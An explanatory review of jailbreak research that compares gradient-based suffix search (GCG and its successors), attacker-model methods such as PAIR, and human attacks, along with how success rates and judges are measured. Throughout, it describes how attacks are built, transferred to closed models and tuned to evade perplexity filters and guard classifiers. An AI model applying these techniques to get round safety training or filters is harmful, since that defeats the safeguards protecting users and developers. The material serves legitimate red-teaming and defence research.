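# Gradient-based jailbreaks compared with attacks written by humans and by language models

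## Jailbreaks, who makes them and how their success is measured

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Language models learn to write from huge collections of internet text, some of which explains how to commit crimes or harass people. Without safeguards, a model can reproduce this material on request. Developers therefore add safety training, a round of fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

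In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) considered their results consistent with an earlier conjecture that training that weakens an unwanted behaviour without removing it leaves the model open to prompts that bring the behaviour back.

Willison (2024), a software developer, complained on his blog that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model act against its developer's intentions. In a prompt injection, an outsider targets the user by planting text in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email. If the model follows the planted text, it may leak the user's private data or delete files. Many attack methods work for both, so researchers often test jailbreaks and prompt injections together.

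### The loop that attackers share

Jailbreaks come from numerical search, from language models that write prompts (attacker models), and from people. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve published defences. They describe all three kinds of attack as versions of one loop, in which the attacker proposes a candidate, scores it, selects the best so far and updates whatever produces the next one.

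| Step | Numerical search | Attacker model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Swap single tokens (the word fragments a model reads) in a string | Write a new prompt in ordinary language | Think up a new wording, scenario or turn of conversation |
| Score | Compute how probable a chosen opening phrase of agreement has become | Rate the target model's reply, often with another model's help | Read the reply |
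| Select | Keep the string with the best score | Keep the prompts that came closest | Stay with the approach that came closest |
| Update | Start the next round from that string | Take in the reply and its rating, or adjust the attacker model's weights | Revise the guess about why the target refused |

Automated attacks differ widely in how many candidates they try. According to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known numerical search, evaluates about 256,000 candidate strings for one harmful request at its default settings. PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites its prompt after reading each reply, tries at most 60 prompts. The gap in computation is much smaller, because PAIR has to generate whole prompts and replies.

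Volume here means the number of candidate attacks tried, regardless of their quality. Targeted intelligence means using an understanding of the target model and its replies to choose the next attempt. The question is whether success comes from the number of attempts or the quality of each one. In practice, attacks mix the two. GCG's gradients carry information about the target, even though nothing in the procedure represents a reason for refusing, and anyone can run an attacker model thousands of times. Nasr and colleagues recruited more than 500 people for their human attacks, which is also a form of volume.

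Gradient methods fool image classifiers far more effectively than any human could, and they need little computation. Pixel values vary continuously, so a gradient shows which small step will help. Text has no equivalent small steps, because changing one word can shift a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) estimated that GCG, a gradient-based attack on language models, needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. Zou and colleagues nevertheless suspected in 2023 that automated attacks, being faster and more effective than manual work, might make many existing safeguards insufficient. By 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues were writing that expert humans routinely outperform the automated methods. Nasr and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote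 both that paper and the one by Zou and colleagues.

Builders of safeguards need to know whether an attack comes from blind optimization or from an adversary who reasons, because a defence against the first may do little against the second. A provider can watch for accounts that send thousands of near-identical prompts, and it can filter out gibberish. Jain and colleagues caught almost every GCG string by measuring how improbable its text was, though their filter also flagged up to about 10% of ordinary instructions. Either measure is unlikely to catch a person who writes a few fluent prompts. Training has a similar limitation. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a model against GCG and cut that attack's success to 5.9%, compared with roughly 30% for the most robust rival models, but the same training helped less against PAIR.

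### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. White-box attackers have the target's weights and can compute gradients through them. Some black-box attackers see the probability the target assigns to each possible next token, while others see only the text of the reply.

GCG needs white-box access because it uses gradients to pick its token swaps. A search that proposes swaps at random needs only the model's output probabilities, which show whether a swap made the desired opening more likely. Attacker models and people need only the model's text output. The companies behind the leading commercial chatbots keep their weights secret, so a gradient attacker has to optimize a string on an open model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the closed model.

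Jain and colleagues point out that someone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune the refusals away and so doesn't need a jailbreak. White-box attacks, which use those weights, are still useful for stress-testing a model and for finding strings that may transfer to other models.

### Counting successes

Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which an attack gets the forbidden result. Studies differ in what they count as a case. Mazeika and colleagues count each finished attack prompt, which the target answers once. Many other studies count each harmful request and allow many attempts at it.

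Suppose three attackers each try five requests, with ten attempts per request. The numbers below are invented. The cells for each request show how many of the ten attempts succeeded.

| | Attacker A | Attacker B | Attacker C | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 of 30 |
| Request 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 30 |
| Request 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 30 |
| Request 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 30 |
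| Request 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| **ASR per attempt** | 16% | 6% | 2% | 8% |
| **ASR per request** | 20% | 60% | 20% | 80% |

Attacker A has the highest success rate per attempt, while attacker B has the highest per request. The 80% is an ensemble attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests on which at least one of several attacks succeeds, and every individual attacker scores well below it. Real results also rise when attacks are combined. Against GPT-3.5, Zou and colleagues got 47.4% with one GCG suffix and 86.6% when they counted a success for any of several suffixes.

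Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues took the figure of 392 from an earlier comparison between GCG and a method that varies how the target samples its answers. That method drew 392 answers per request and submitted the one that looked most harmful, while GCG got a single answer. The reported success rates were 89% for the sampling method and 31% for GCG, but they argue convincingly that the two figures measure different things.

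Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, Meta's small open model. They sent each request 50 times at a very random sampling setting, and for 83% of the requests at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study did only slightly better on this model, at 88%, though with a different judge. The result should be discounted somewhat because many of the requests were mild. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and Chouldechova and colleagues themselves argue that answering it would not violate any reasonable reading of a provider's rules.

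### AdvBench and HarmBench

The choice of requests thus matters as much as how successes are counted. Zou and colleagues built AdvBench to test GCG. It has 500 harmful strings, which the target model must reproduce exactly, and about 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions, for which any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success. Most later work uses the behaviours, which are repetitive. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520 behaviours.

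Mazeika and colleagues designed HarmBench to be broader and to let researchers compare attacks under fixed conditions. Its 510 behaviours consist of 200 ordinary requests, 100 that ask for copyrighted text, 100 that come with a supporting document and 110 that come with an image. The requests with documents test for help that a search engine could not give. One of the researchers spent ten minutes on each of 20 sampled behaviours and found answers online for half of the AdvBench sample, but for none of the HarmBench requests with documents. HarmBench also reserves 410 behaviours as a test set, on which nobody may tune an attack or a defence.

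These collections are still small, and many papers use only part of one. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests give a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 58% for the true success rate, so a lead of a few points on a sample that size is very weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

### Who decides that an attack worked

A person, a simple program or another language model may judge whether a jailbreak succeeded. Early studies often used a program that searched each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted a success when it found none. This method treats any reply without an explicit refusal as harmful. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 from just translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They call such results empty jailbreaks.

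To measure the error, they had people grade 1,361 replies from 0 to 1. Phrase matching overshot the human grades by 0.48 on average. Its ranking of jailbreak methods also correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39), so it tended to rank weaker methods higher. Their explanation is that the jailbreaks that best suppress refusals also tend to make the answers worse. When they applied the same jailbreaks to a model without safety training, and to harmless exam questions, the methods best at preventing refusals tended to produce poorer answers. Phrase matching also depends on where the reply is cut off. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens generated could change the measured attack success rate by up to 30%.

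Model judges read the reply for its content, but they do not all look for the same thing. The HarmBench judge accepts a clear attempt at the behaviour, even if the resulting code would not run. The StrongREJECT judge gives credit for usefulness:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. Someone worried about real-world damage should prefer the StrongREJECT score. For the question of whether safety training broke, an attempt is already a failure, and the HarmBench criterion fits better.

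Both judges ranked jailbreak methods much as people did in Souly and colleagues' test, but when Beyer and colleagues later ran the two on more than five million replies, the judges differed by up to 25% on particular attacks. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers graded 6,642 replies to attacks and to plain harmful requests. On samples balanced between harmful and harmless replies, model judges performed close to chance. The HarmBench judge was right about 45% of the time on one model's replies to plain requests and 58% on another's. The labellers saw only replies that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to classify. But flagged replies are the ones that reported success rates count as successes. Polling several judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and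 were wrong.

A judge's false positives inflate the measured success of some attacks more than others. The formula for repeated attempts also applies to these errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, 392 harmless replies will yield at least one false success 98% of the time. This favours attacks that submit many replies to the judge. GCG in its usual form does not benefit, because it selects among its 256,000 candidates by a numerical score and submits only the reply to the final string. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request, had the highest ASR before correction for false positives and the lowest after it. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking successes by hand, especially for attacks that make many attempts, and Nasr and colleagues checked all of theirs this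 way.

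## Gradient search for adversarial suffixes

Gradient attacks on image classifiers work so well because they can change every pixel at once. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of about 150,000 numbers. One gradient computation shows, for every number in the list, whether a slight increase or decrease would push the classifier towards a mistake. Shifting one number by an invisible amount has almost no effect, but these small effects add up to a large one when all 150,000 numbers shift in the damaging direction, and the picture still looks the same to a person. According to Jain and colleagues, such an attack takes one to five gradient computations.

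Most of a language model can be attacked the same way. Its first layer turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and every later layer works on continuous values. Zou and colleagues found it relatively trivial to attack a model by adjusting the embeddings directly. But the optimized embeddings lie between those of real tokens, and public chatbots accept only text. Rounding each embedding to a real token tends to ruin the attack. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, report that rounding sharply raises the loss, the number the attack tries to minimize. So the attacker has to search among whole tokens, which can't be adjusted gradually.

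### How GCG works

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches among whole tokens, using the gradient only as a guide. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds an adversarial suffix of 20 tokens, initially all exclamation marks.

The search looks for a suffix that makes the target model open its reply with an affirmative phrase that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". Zou and colleagues expected a model that started this way to go on to answer the request. They didn't target a complete harmful answer because they would have had to choose one out of the many that would do. They didn't target the word "Sure" alone because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make that word more likely.

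The loss measures how unlikely the phrase still is:

L = −log p(target | prompt).

Here p is the product of the probabilities of the phrase's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss is about 13.8 when p is one in a million, about 0.7 when p is one half, and 0 when p is 1.

To get a gradient for tokens, GCG borrows a trick from earlier work. It writes each suffix token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, in which the current token's entry is 1 and all the others are 0. The loss varies smoothly with these entries, so the gradient assigns a number g to every vocabulary token at every position in the suffix. If token b replaces token a, the loss should change by roughly

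g(b) − g(a).

The tokens with the most negative g are therefore the most promising replacements. But this estimate is poor. A gradient describes tiny changes, and a swap moves one entry all the way from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. GCG therefore uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist and then tests real strings. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, one step at the default settings goes like this:

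1. Compute the gradient once. This gives a rough score for all 640,000 possible single swaps (20 positions times 32,000 tokens).
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient. That leaves 5,120 swaps.
3. Pick 512 of these at random and run the model on each resulting string to get its exact loss.
4. Keep the string with the lowest loss, even if it is worse than the string from the previous step, and start again from there.

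A suffix of 20 tokens can take 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible values. A run of 500 steps with 512 candidates each tests 256,000 of them. Random guessing with that many tries would almost certainly fail unless working suffixes were very common. GCG does better because each guess builds on an earlier string that scored well, and because it uses the 500 gradients to roughly score about 320 million swaps, nearly all of which it never runs.

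The same procedure can search for a universal suffix, a single string that works on many requests. To do this, GCG limits the size of each gradient, then sums the losses and gradients over several requests. It starts with one request and adds the next only once the suffix works on all the earlier ones, which Zou and colleagues found more effective than optimizing for all of them from the start. Summing over several models as well makes the suffix more likely to transfer to other models. The models used in the search must have the same tokenizer, because otherwise their gradients refer to different vocabularies.

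### Results on open models in 2023

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with its direct predecessor, AutoPrompt, in attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot trained on ChatGPT's answers. AutoPrompt picks one position in the string and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG draws candidates from all 20 positions in every batch. Both methods tested the same number of candidates.

| Task | AutoPrompt, Vicuna | GCG, Vicuna | AutoPrompt, Llama 2 | GCG, Llama 2 |
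|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an exact harmful string | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
| Comply with a request, one suffix per request | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| Comply with new requests, one universal suffix | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

The exact strings are the clearest test of the search itself, because success depends only on whether the model produces the string, and nobody has to judge the reply. On this task, a seemingly minor change to the algorithm raised the success rate from 25% to 88% on one model and from 3% to 57% on the other, without testing more candidates at each step. Two earlier methods, which optimize in continuous space and then round to real tokens, didn't reproduce any of the strings.

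The Llama 2 result in the last row is surprising. Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix on 25 requests, and it worked on 84% of 100 new ones, whereas suffixes tailored to single requests worked on only 56%. One reason may be that the universal search uses more computation, since it runs each candidate on up to 25 requests. Another may be that a suffix optimized on many requests is less likely to lower the loss through a quirk of one request.

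### Transfer to closed models

To attack closed models, Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open models, and tried them on commercial chatbots with 388 new requests. The ensemble of suffixes succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 66.0% to PaLM-2, 47.9% to Claude 1, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. One of the researchers then reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5 and got nearly all of them through. The PaLM-2 figure is generous because they counted a prompt as successful if any of eight replies complied.

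The high score on GPT-3.5 is probably due in part to Vicuna's having been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Attacks on image classifiers transfer much better between a model and its imitation than between unrelated models. Zou and colleagues suggested this explanation and proposed testing it by building imitations of Claude and GPT-4. They also noted that Claude's chat interface seemed to block some requests before the model answered, which would lower the score for reasons unrelated to safety training.

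Searching longer didn't reliably make a suffix more successful on closed models and could make it less so. When Zou and colleagues optimized a suffix on four open models at once, its success on closed models rose during the first half of the run, as the loss fell. In the second half, the loss flattened and success on the closed models declined. The search had apparently begun to fit peculiarities of the four open models. An attacker who can't measure success on the target model has no obvious way to know when to stop.

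Newer open models resist transferred strings too. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) optimized GCG strings on each of five open chat models of about 7 billion parameters and tried them on the other four. Transferred strings worked for 52% to 73% of requests on Vicuna and 31% to 59% on Mistral, but for at most 5% on Qwen2.5 and 1% on Llama 2. These figures allow each string two tries, one before the request and one after it. Transfer seems to depend far more on how weakly the target model is defended than on which model the string was optimized on, though the best strings against both Vicuna and Mistral came from Llama 2, the model on which transferred strings did worst.

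### Why filters catch the suffixes

GCG's loss doesn't reward readable text. At each position the search takes whichever of 32,000 tokens lowers the loss, and very few of those tokens would continue the sentence naturally. Most of the resulting suffixes are gibberish, though occasionally one contains something like a human instruction. Zou and colleagues found one that included a request to repeat the first sentence with "Sure" in it, which is close to what the loss rewards. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) contrasts GCG's suffixes with handmade jailbreaks whose logic anyone can follow, such as the story of a grandmother who used to explain bomb-making at bedtime.

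Gibberish is easy to detect with a language model, because predicting text is what language models do. The usual measure is perplexity:

log(perplexity) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where n is the number of tokens in the text. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was on average as uncertain about the next token as if it had been choosing among 50 equally likely ones. Jain and colleagues rejected any prompt whose perplexity was higher than that of every plain request in AdvBench. A second version of the filter checked stretches of ten tokens, so that a fluent request could not hide a garbled ending. Across five models, at most 1% of the GCG prompts passed the plain filter, and none passed the one with the ten-token window.

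The filters also flagged some normal instructions from ordinary users, on average 6% for the plain filter and 9% for the windowed one. The windowed rate varied from 2% to 16% between models. Jain and colleagues considered this too many to reject outright and suggested using a flag to trigger further checks.

An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the loss:

L = (1 − α) L(target) + α L(perplexity),

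where α sets how much fluency counts. Against an image classifier an extra condition like this would hardly slow the attacker down. Against text it nearly stopped GCG. With α at 0.1, almost every string passed the plain filter but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and by then the attack worked little better than the bare request. Any higher weight made it useless. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 helped somewhat, raising the success rate before filtering from 32% to 52% and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. Jain and colleagues were careful to say that the filter held up against the optimizers available in 2023. That qualification turned out to matter.

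### When the opening phrase is not enough

Optimizing a suffix to produce an agreeing opening phrase has also become less reliable. In 2023 Zou and colleagues observed that a model that began by agreeing usually went on to give the harmful content, but many newer models agree and then give nothing useful.

For *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran 800 GCG attacks on Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 and labelled every reply by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed to produce a complete, on-topic and realistic answer. Most failures on Llama 2 were refusals. Gemma 2 seldom refused, but it would produce the opening phrase the attack targeted and then stop or drift into something harmless. One reply to a question about planting a bomb on a plane gave gardening tips.

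The reason lies in what the loss adds up. The probability of an opening phrase is the total probability of all replies that begin with it:

p(phrase | prompt) = Σ p(phrase + continuation | prompt).

The probability of the opening phrase is the sum of the probabilities of all replies that begin with it, including harmful replies, jokes, warnings and replies that break off. GCG can push this sum towards 1 by making any of them likely. Zhu and colleagues found this pattern in their tests. As the loss fell, refusals became rarer, but incomplete and off-topic answers took their place, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. They also skipped the search and typed the opening phrase into the model's reply themselves, which is equivalent to a loss of zero, and most replies still failed.

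Using a fixed target phrase also makes the search needlessly hard. Llama 3 usually opens with "Here" and rarely with "Sure", so GCG has to change a word choice that has nothing to do with safety. Zhu and colleagues replaced the standard phrase with phrases chosen for each model and request. They took candidates from models without safety training and favoured those that the target model was already fairly likely to generate and that usually led to a harmful answer once generated.

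With 20-token suffixes, the new phrases raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 13% to 55%. With 40-token suffixes it rose from 16% to 70%, and when the search could write the whole prompt it rose from 14% to 80%. Zhu and colleagues used the same judge to choose the phrases and to score the results, which could inflate the gains, but three other judges also showed improvements. With the old phrase, doubling the suffix length barely raised the success rate on Llama 3 and slightly lowered it on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. The large gains came from changing the search's goal, which people did after looking at how the replies failed.

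### Better optimizers and other positions

Other researchers have changed nearly every part of GCG. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) lists methods that start from better suffixes, methods that penalize refusals as well as rewarding agreement, and AmpleGCG, which trains a model on successful suffixes to generate new ones. The paper itself proposes running many short searches and continuing the promising ones, instead of running one long search. People designed these methods, but AI agents have since begun to write such optimizers too.

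Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, tracked the loss on each token of the opening phrase and found that the first token was the hardest to elicit. Once the model outputs "Sure", the rest of the phrase follows more easily, but the standard loss weights every token equally. They therefore searched for a suffix that produces the first word before optimizing for the full phrase. With the same total of 500 steps, this doubled the success rate of a universal suffix on Llama 2, from 19.5% to 39.0% of HarmBench test requests.

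Hu and colleagues returned to continuous optimization and dealt with the rounding problem gradually. Their method treats each suffix token as a mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, which an ordinary gradient method can adjust smoothly. It then allows fewer and fewer tokens in each mixture, so that almost no rounding is needed at the end. The mixtures stay broad while the model still gets many tokens of the target phrase wrong, and each must shrink to a single token when the model gets them all right. On 520 AdvBench requests to Llama 2, the method succeeded 96.2% of the time, compared with 53.8% for GCG, and used slightly less computation.

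It also reached 26.5% on the model that Mazeika and colleagues trained to resist GCG. Hu and colleagues report that earlier token-level attacks reached nearly 0% on that model. Training against GCG evidently left weaknesses that a better optimizer could exploit.

The search has also become faster. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, use a similar relaxation, adding random noise to keep the search from getting stuck and gradually sharpening the mixtures towards single tokens. Their search took 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 for GCG on the same hardware. However, they scored it by looking for refusal phrases, a method that can greatly overstate success. In another experiment, they aimed GCG at a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals, instead of at an opening phrase. On Llama 2, the best version scored 91% and plain GCG 76% by phrase matching,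 but only 1% and 0% according to the HarmBench judge.

Plain GCG's success rate on Llama 2 varies widely between studies. With a separate suffix for each AdvBench request, Zou and colleagues report 56%, Hu and colleagues 54%, Eddoubi and colleagues 40% and Zhu and colleagues 13%. Zhu and colleagues ran twice as many steps as Zou and colleagues, but they also used the strictest judge and chose especially harmful requests. A reported improvement over GCG therefore means little unless the same study also ran GCG.

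Putting the adversarial tokens at the end of the prompt was another inherited choice. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took 50 harmful requests and ran a short GCG search at every point where tokens could go, including between the words of the request. The end of the prompt never gave the lowest loss. Searching every position takes a lot of computation, so their method instead inserts a dummy token at each one and measures how much attention it receives just before the model starts to reply (attention is the set of weights by which a model draws on earlier tokens). It then spreads the 20 adversarial tokens over the positions that receive the most attention. On average, this raised attack success by 14% over GCG-style methods, and by 42% when a filter screened the input.

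Eddoubi and colleagues compared only two positions, before and after the request, and their results were more mixed. Placing the string first worked better on Qwen2.5 (60% against 45%), but placing it last worked better on Mistral (94% against 71%) and slightly better on three other models. In successful attacks with the string first, attention was higher on the harmful request than on the string in most layers of the model. Attention may be a good guide to some positions but not others. Both studies establish that testing a defence only against suffixes is incomplete.

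### Attacks that people can read

Jain and colleagues had shown that GCG has difficulty finding suffixes that are both fluent and effective. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by taking candidate tokens from a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in blanks anywhere in a text. Most candidates are therefore plausible English before the search scores them.

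The GCD attack starts from 80 blanks. At each step, it chooses 20 positions at random, uses a diffusion model to find the 32 most likely tokens for each, and tests 64 of the 640 options. The target model can't process text with blanks, so the diffusion model first fills in the remaining ones to make a quick draft. GCD scores each draft by the usual loss on an opening phrase plus a penalty for high perplexity, and keeps the token that led to the best-scoring draft. It runs for at most 800 steps, or about 51,000 candidates, which is a fifth of GCG's usual number. It needs the target model's output probabilities but no gradients.

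Turbal and colleagues tested the attack on 48 requests from JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests, and used HarmBench's judge to determine whether it succeeded. Their perplexity filter rejected any prompt less fluent than 90% of real users' prompts.

| Target model | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | GCD | GCG with filter | GCD with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4% | 0% | 4% | 85% | 0% | 85% |
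| Qwen2.5 7B | 4% | 69% | 25% | 98% | 0% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 77% | 42% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 4% | 21% | 71% | 0% | 71% |

The comparison is unfair to GCG. Turbal and colleagues gave every attack at most one hour and compressed the target models to 4-bit precision, which seems to make gradients less useful. On the uncompressed Llama 3 8B, GCG reached 25%. GCD also benefits from a final selection step. After its first success, it collects more prompts, then one language model grades the full replies and another chooses the prompt to submit. Even so, the gap between 85% and 25% is wide, and these details don't affect the results with the filter, because GCG's gibberish fails however long the attack runs.

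The fluency comes from the penalty as much as from the diffusion model. Without the penalty, average perplexity on Llama 3 8B rose from 78 to 949, and success behind the filter fell from 85% to 17%. Evading guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content, also depended on a dedicated term. When Turbal and colleagues added one for Meta's Llama Guard, the attack got past it and succeeded on 88% of requests, compared with none without the term. Readable text alone is therefore not enough, because the attacker also has to know which filter is in place and be able to score prompts against it. The other attacks in the comparison had no such term, so their poor results behind Llama Guard are weak evidence of how they would perform if adapted.

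GCD shows that the search can work without gradients but still needs feedback. When Turbal and colleagues had it pick candidates at random instead of by loss, it went from producing the exact opening phrase on every request to never producing it, even though the candidates still came from a model that could write English and had instructions to write a jailbreak.

### Recent open models and models that reason

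Plain GCG has had mixed and often poor results on recent open-weight models. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, extended the tests to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers. The table compares their figures with those from 2026.

| Target model | GCG success | Conditions | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
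| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 63% | 20,000 candidates, GPT-4o as judge | Tan and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40% | 20,000 candidates, GPT-4o as judge | Tan and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45% | Suffix only, GPT-4 as judge | Eddoubi and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | 25% | Uncompressed, HarmBench judge | Turbal and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4% | 20,000 candidates, GPT-4o as judge | Tan and colleagues |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | One hour, 4-bit model, HarmBench judge | Turbal and colleagues |

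The 4% on Llama 3 70B is no better than asking directly. GCG succeeded less often on larger models in these studies, but it was run with small search budgets, and the same budget may achieve less on a large model. Tan and colleagues ran 200 steps of 100 candidates each, less than a tenth of the usual total. Cakar and colleagues saw a similar decline with their faster search on Google's Gemma 3 family, from 58% on the 1-billion-parameter model to 34% at 4 billion and 0% at 12 billion. Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens makes their search harder regardless of safety training, and they couldn't separate the effect of the vocabulary from that of the training. They counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, so the 58% and 34% are probably too high.

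Tan and colleagues also tried to help GCG escape local optima by letting it sometimes accept a worse string. On Llama 3.2 1B, this raised the success rate measured by phrase matching from 69% to 74%, but there was no clear increase in harmful replies as judged by GPT-4o.

GCG is harder to apply to reasoning models. It raises the probability of a fixed phrase at a known place in the reply, but a reasoning model answers only after a chain of thought that can run past 1,000 tokens and changes with the prompt. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes optimizing through the whole chain as infeasible, and its version of GCG instead targets an affirmative phrase at the start of the reasoning. This target is less directly tied to the harmful answer, because a model that begins by agreeing can still decide to refuse during the hundreds of tokens of reasoning that follow.

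This may be part of the reason for the low score on GPT-OSS-20B, though a test of one model with a small budget isn't enough to be sure. The model was more vulnerable when the harmful request was for code. On a set of coding requests written by GPT-4o, GCG succeeded 12% of the time, three times its rate on AdvBench. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model's reasoning often consists of checking whether an answer would be harmful, and that harm is harder to recognize in code. One of their examples is a script that deletes a server's audit logs, which both an intruder and a system administrator might want to do.

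## Language models that write the attacks

Unlike GCG, an attacker model can read the target's refusal, explain what seems to have caused it and use that explanation to write the next prompt. The best-known method of this kind is Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). PAIR was inspired by social engineering, the practice of talking people into breaking rules.

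### How PAIR works

PAIR needs an attacker model, a target model and a judge. The attacker model starts with long instructions that contain the forbidden request, the opening words of the reply it should aim for and a strategy of persuasion. They also include a few example prompts and explain why each might work. Chao and colleagues wrote three versions, which rely on role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority. Each round then has four steps:

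1. The attacker model writes a few sentences that interpret the last reply and say what to change. It then writes a new prompt.
2. The target model answers. It sees only the new prompt, so earlier refusals can't make it more suspicious.
3. The judge reads the prompt and the reply and gives a score.
4. If the judge finds a jailbreak, the search stops. Otherwise the prompt, the reply and the score go into the attacker model's conversation history, and the next round begins.

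Suppose the attacker model presents a request as part of a story, and the target model refuses because the story would contain real instructions. The judge gives the lowest score. The attacker model notes that the fiction did too little to justify the details and writes a version with a fuller setting. This time the target model answers, but with something harmless, so the score barely rises. The attacker model notes that the prompt has drifted from the request, and its third version moves back towards it.

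Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel for each request and stopped each after three rounds, so PAIR sent at most 90 prompts per request. Beyer and colleagues put the maximum at 60, so the limit varies between studies. Each conversation starts with one of the three strategies and shares no information with the others.

### How much the reasoning adds

When Chao and colleagues let the streams run for up to 12 rounds, most successes came from the first or second prompt. After more than 50 rounds the success rate fell, because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. The attacker model writes the first prompt in each stream before any refusal, so much of PAIR's success must come from the model's existing ability to write persuasive prompts, and from having 30 chances to use it.

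Other tests support this. With Vicuna as the target, PAIR succeeded on 93% of 100 requests, compared with 87% without the written assessments and 76% without the example prompts. The same setup that scored 93% here scored 88% in the main experiment, so the six-point drop could be chance, but the 17-point drop probably isn't. The example prompts contain human knowledge about jailbreaks, which the researchers put into the instructions. Role-play alone accounted for 82 of the 88 successes in the main experiment.

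The success rate also depended on the attacker model. Mixtral, an open model, reached 88%, Vicuna 78% and GPT-3.5 69%. Chao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's safety training made it a worse attacker, and that it was also harder to keep to the required output format.

### PAIR and GCG on the same models

Chao and colleagues compared PAIR with GCG on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench and a sample of 50 from AdvBench. GCG is a white-box attack, so they could run it only on the two open models.

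| Target model | PAIR, JailbreakBench | GCG, JailbreakBench | PAIR, AdvBench | GCG, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 56% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 2% | 10% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | – | 60% | – |
| GPT-4 | 48% | – | 62% | – |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | – | 6% | – |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | 6% | – |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | – | 72% | – |

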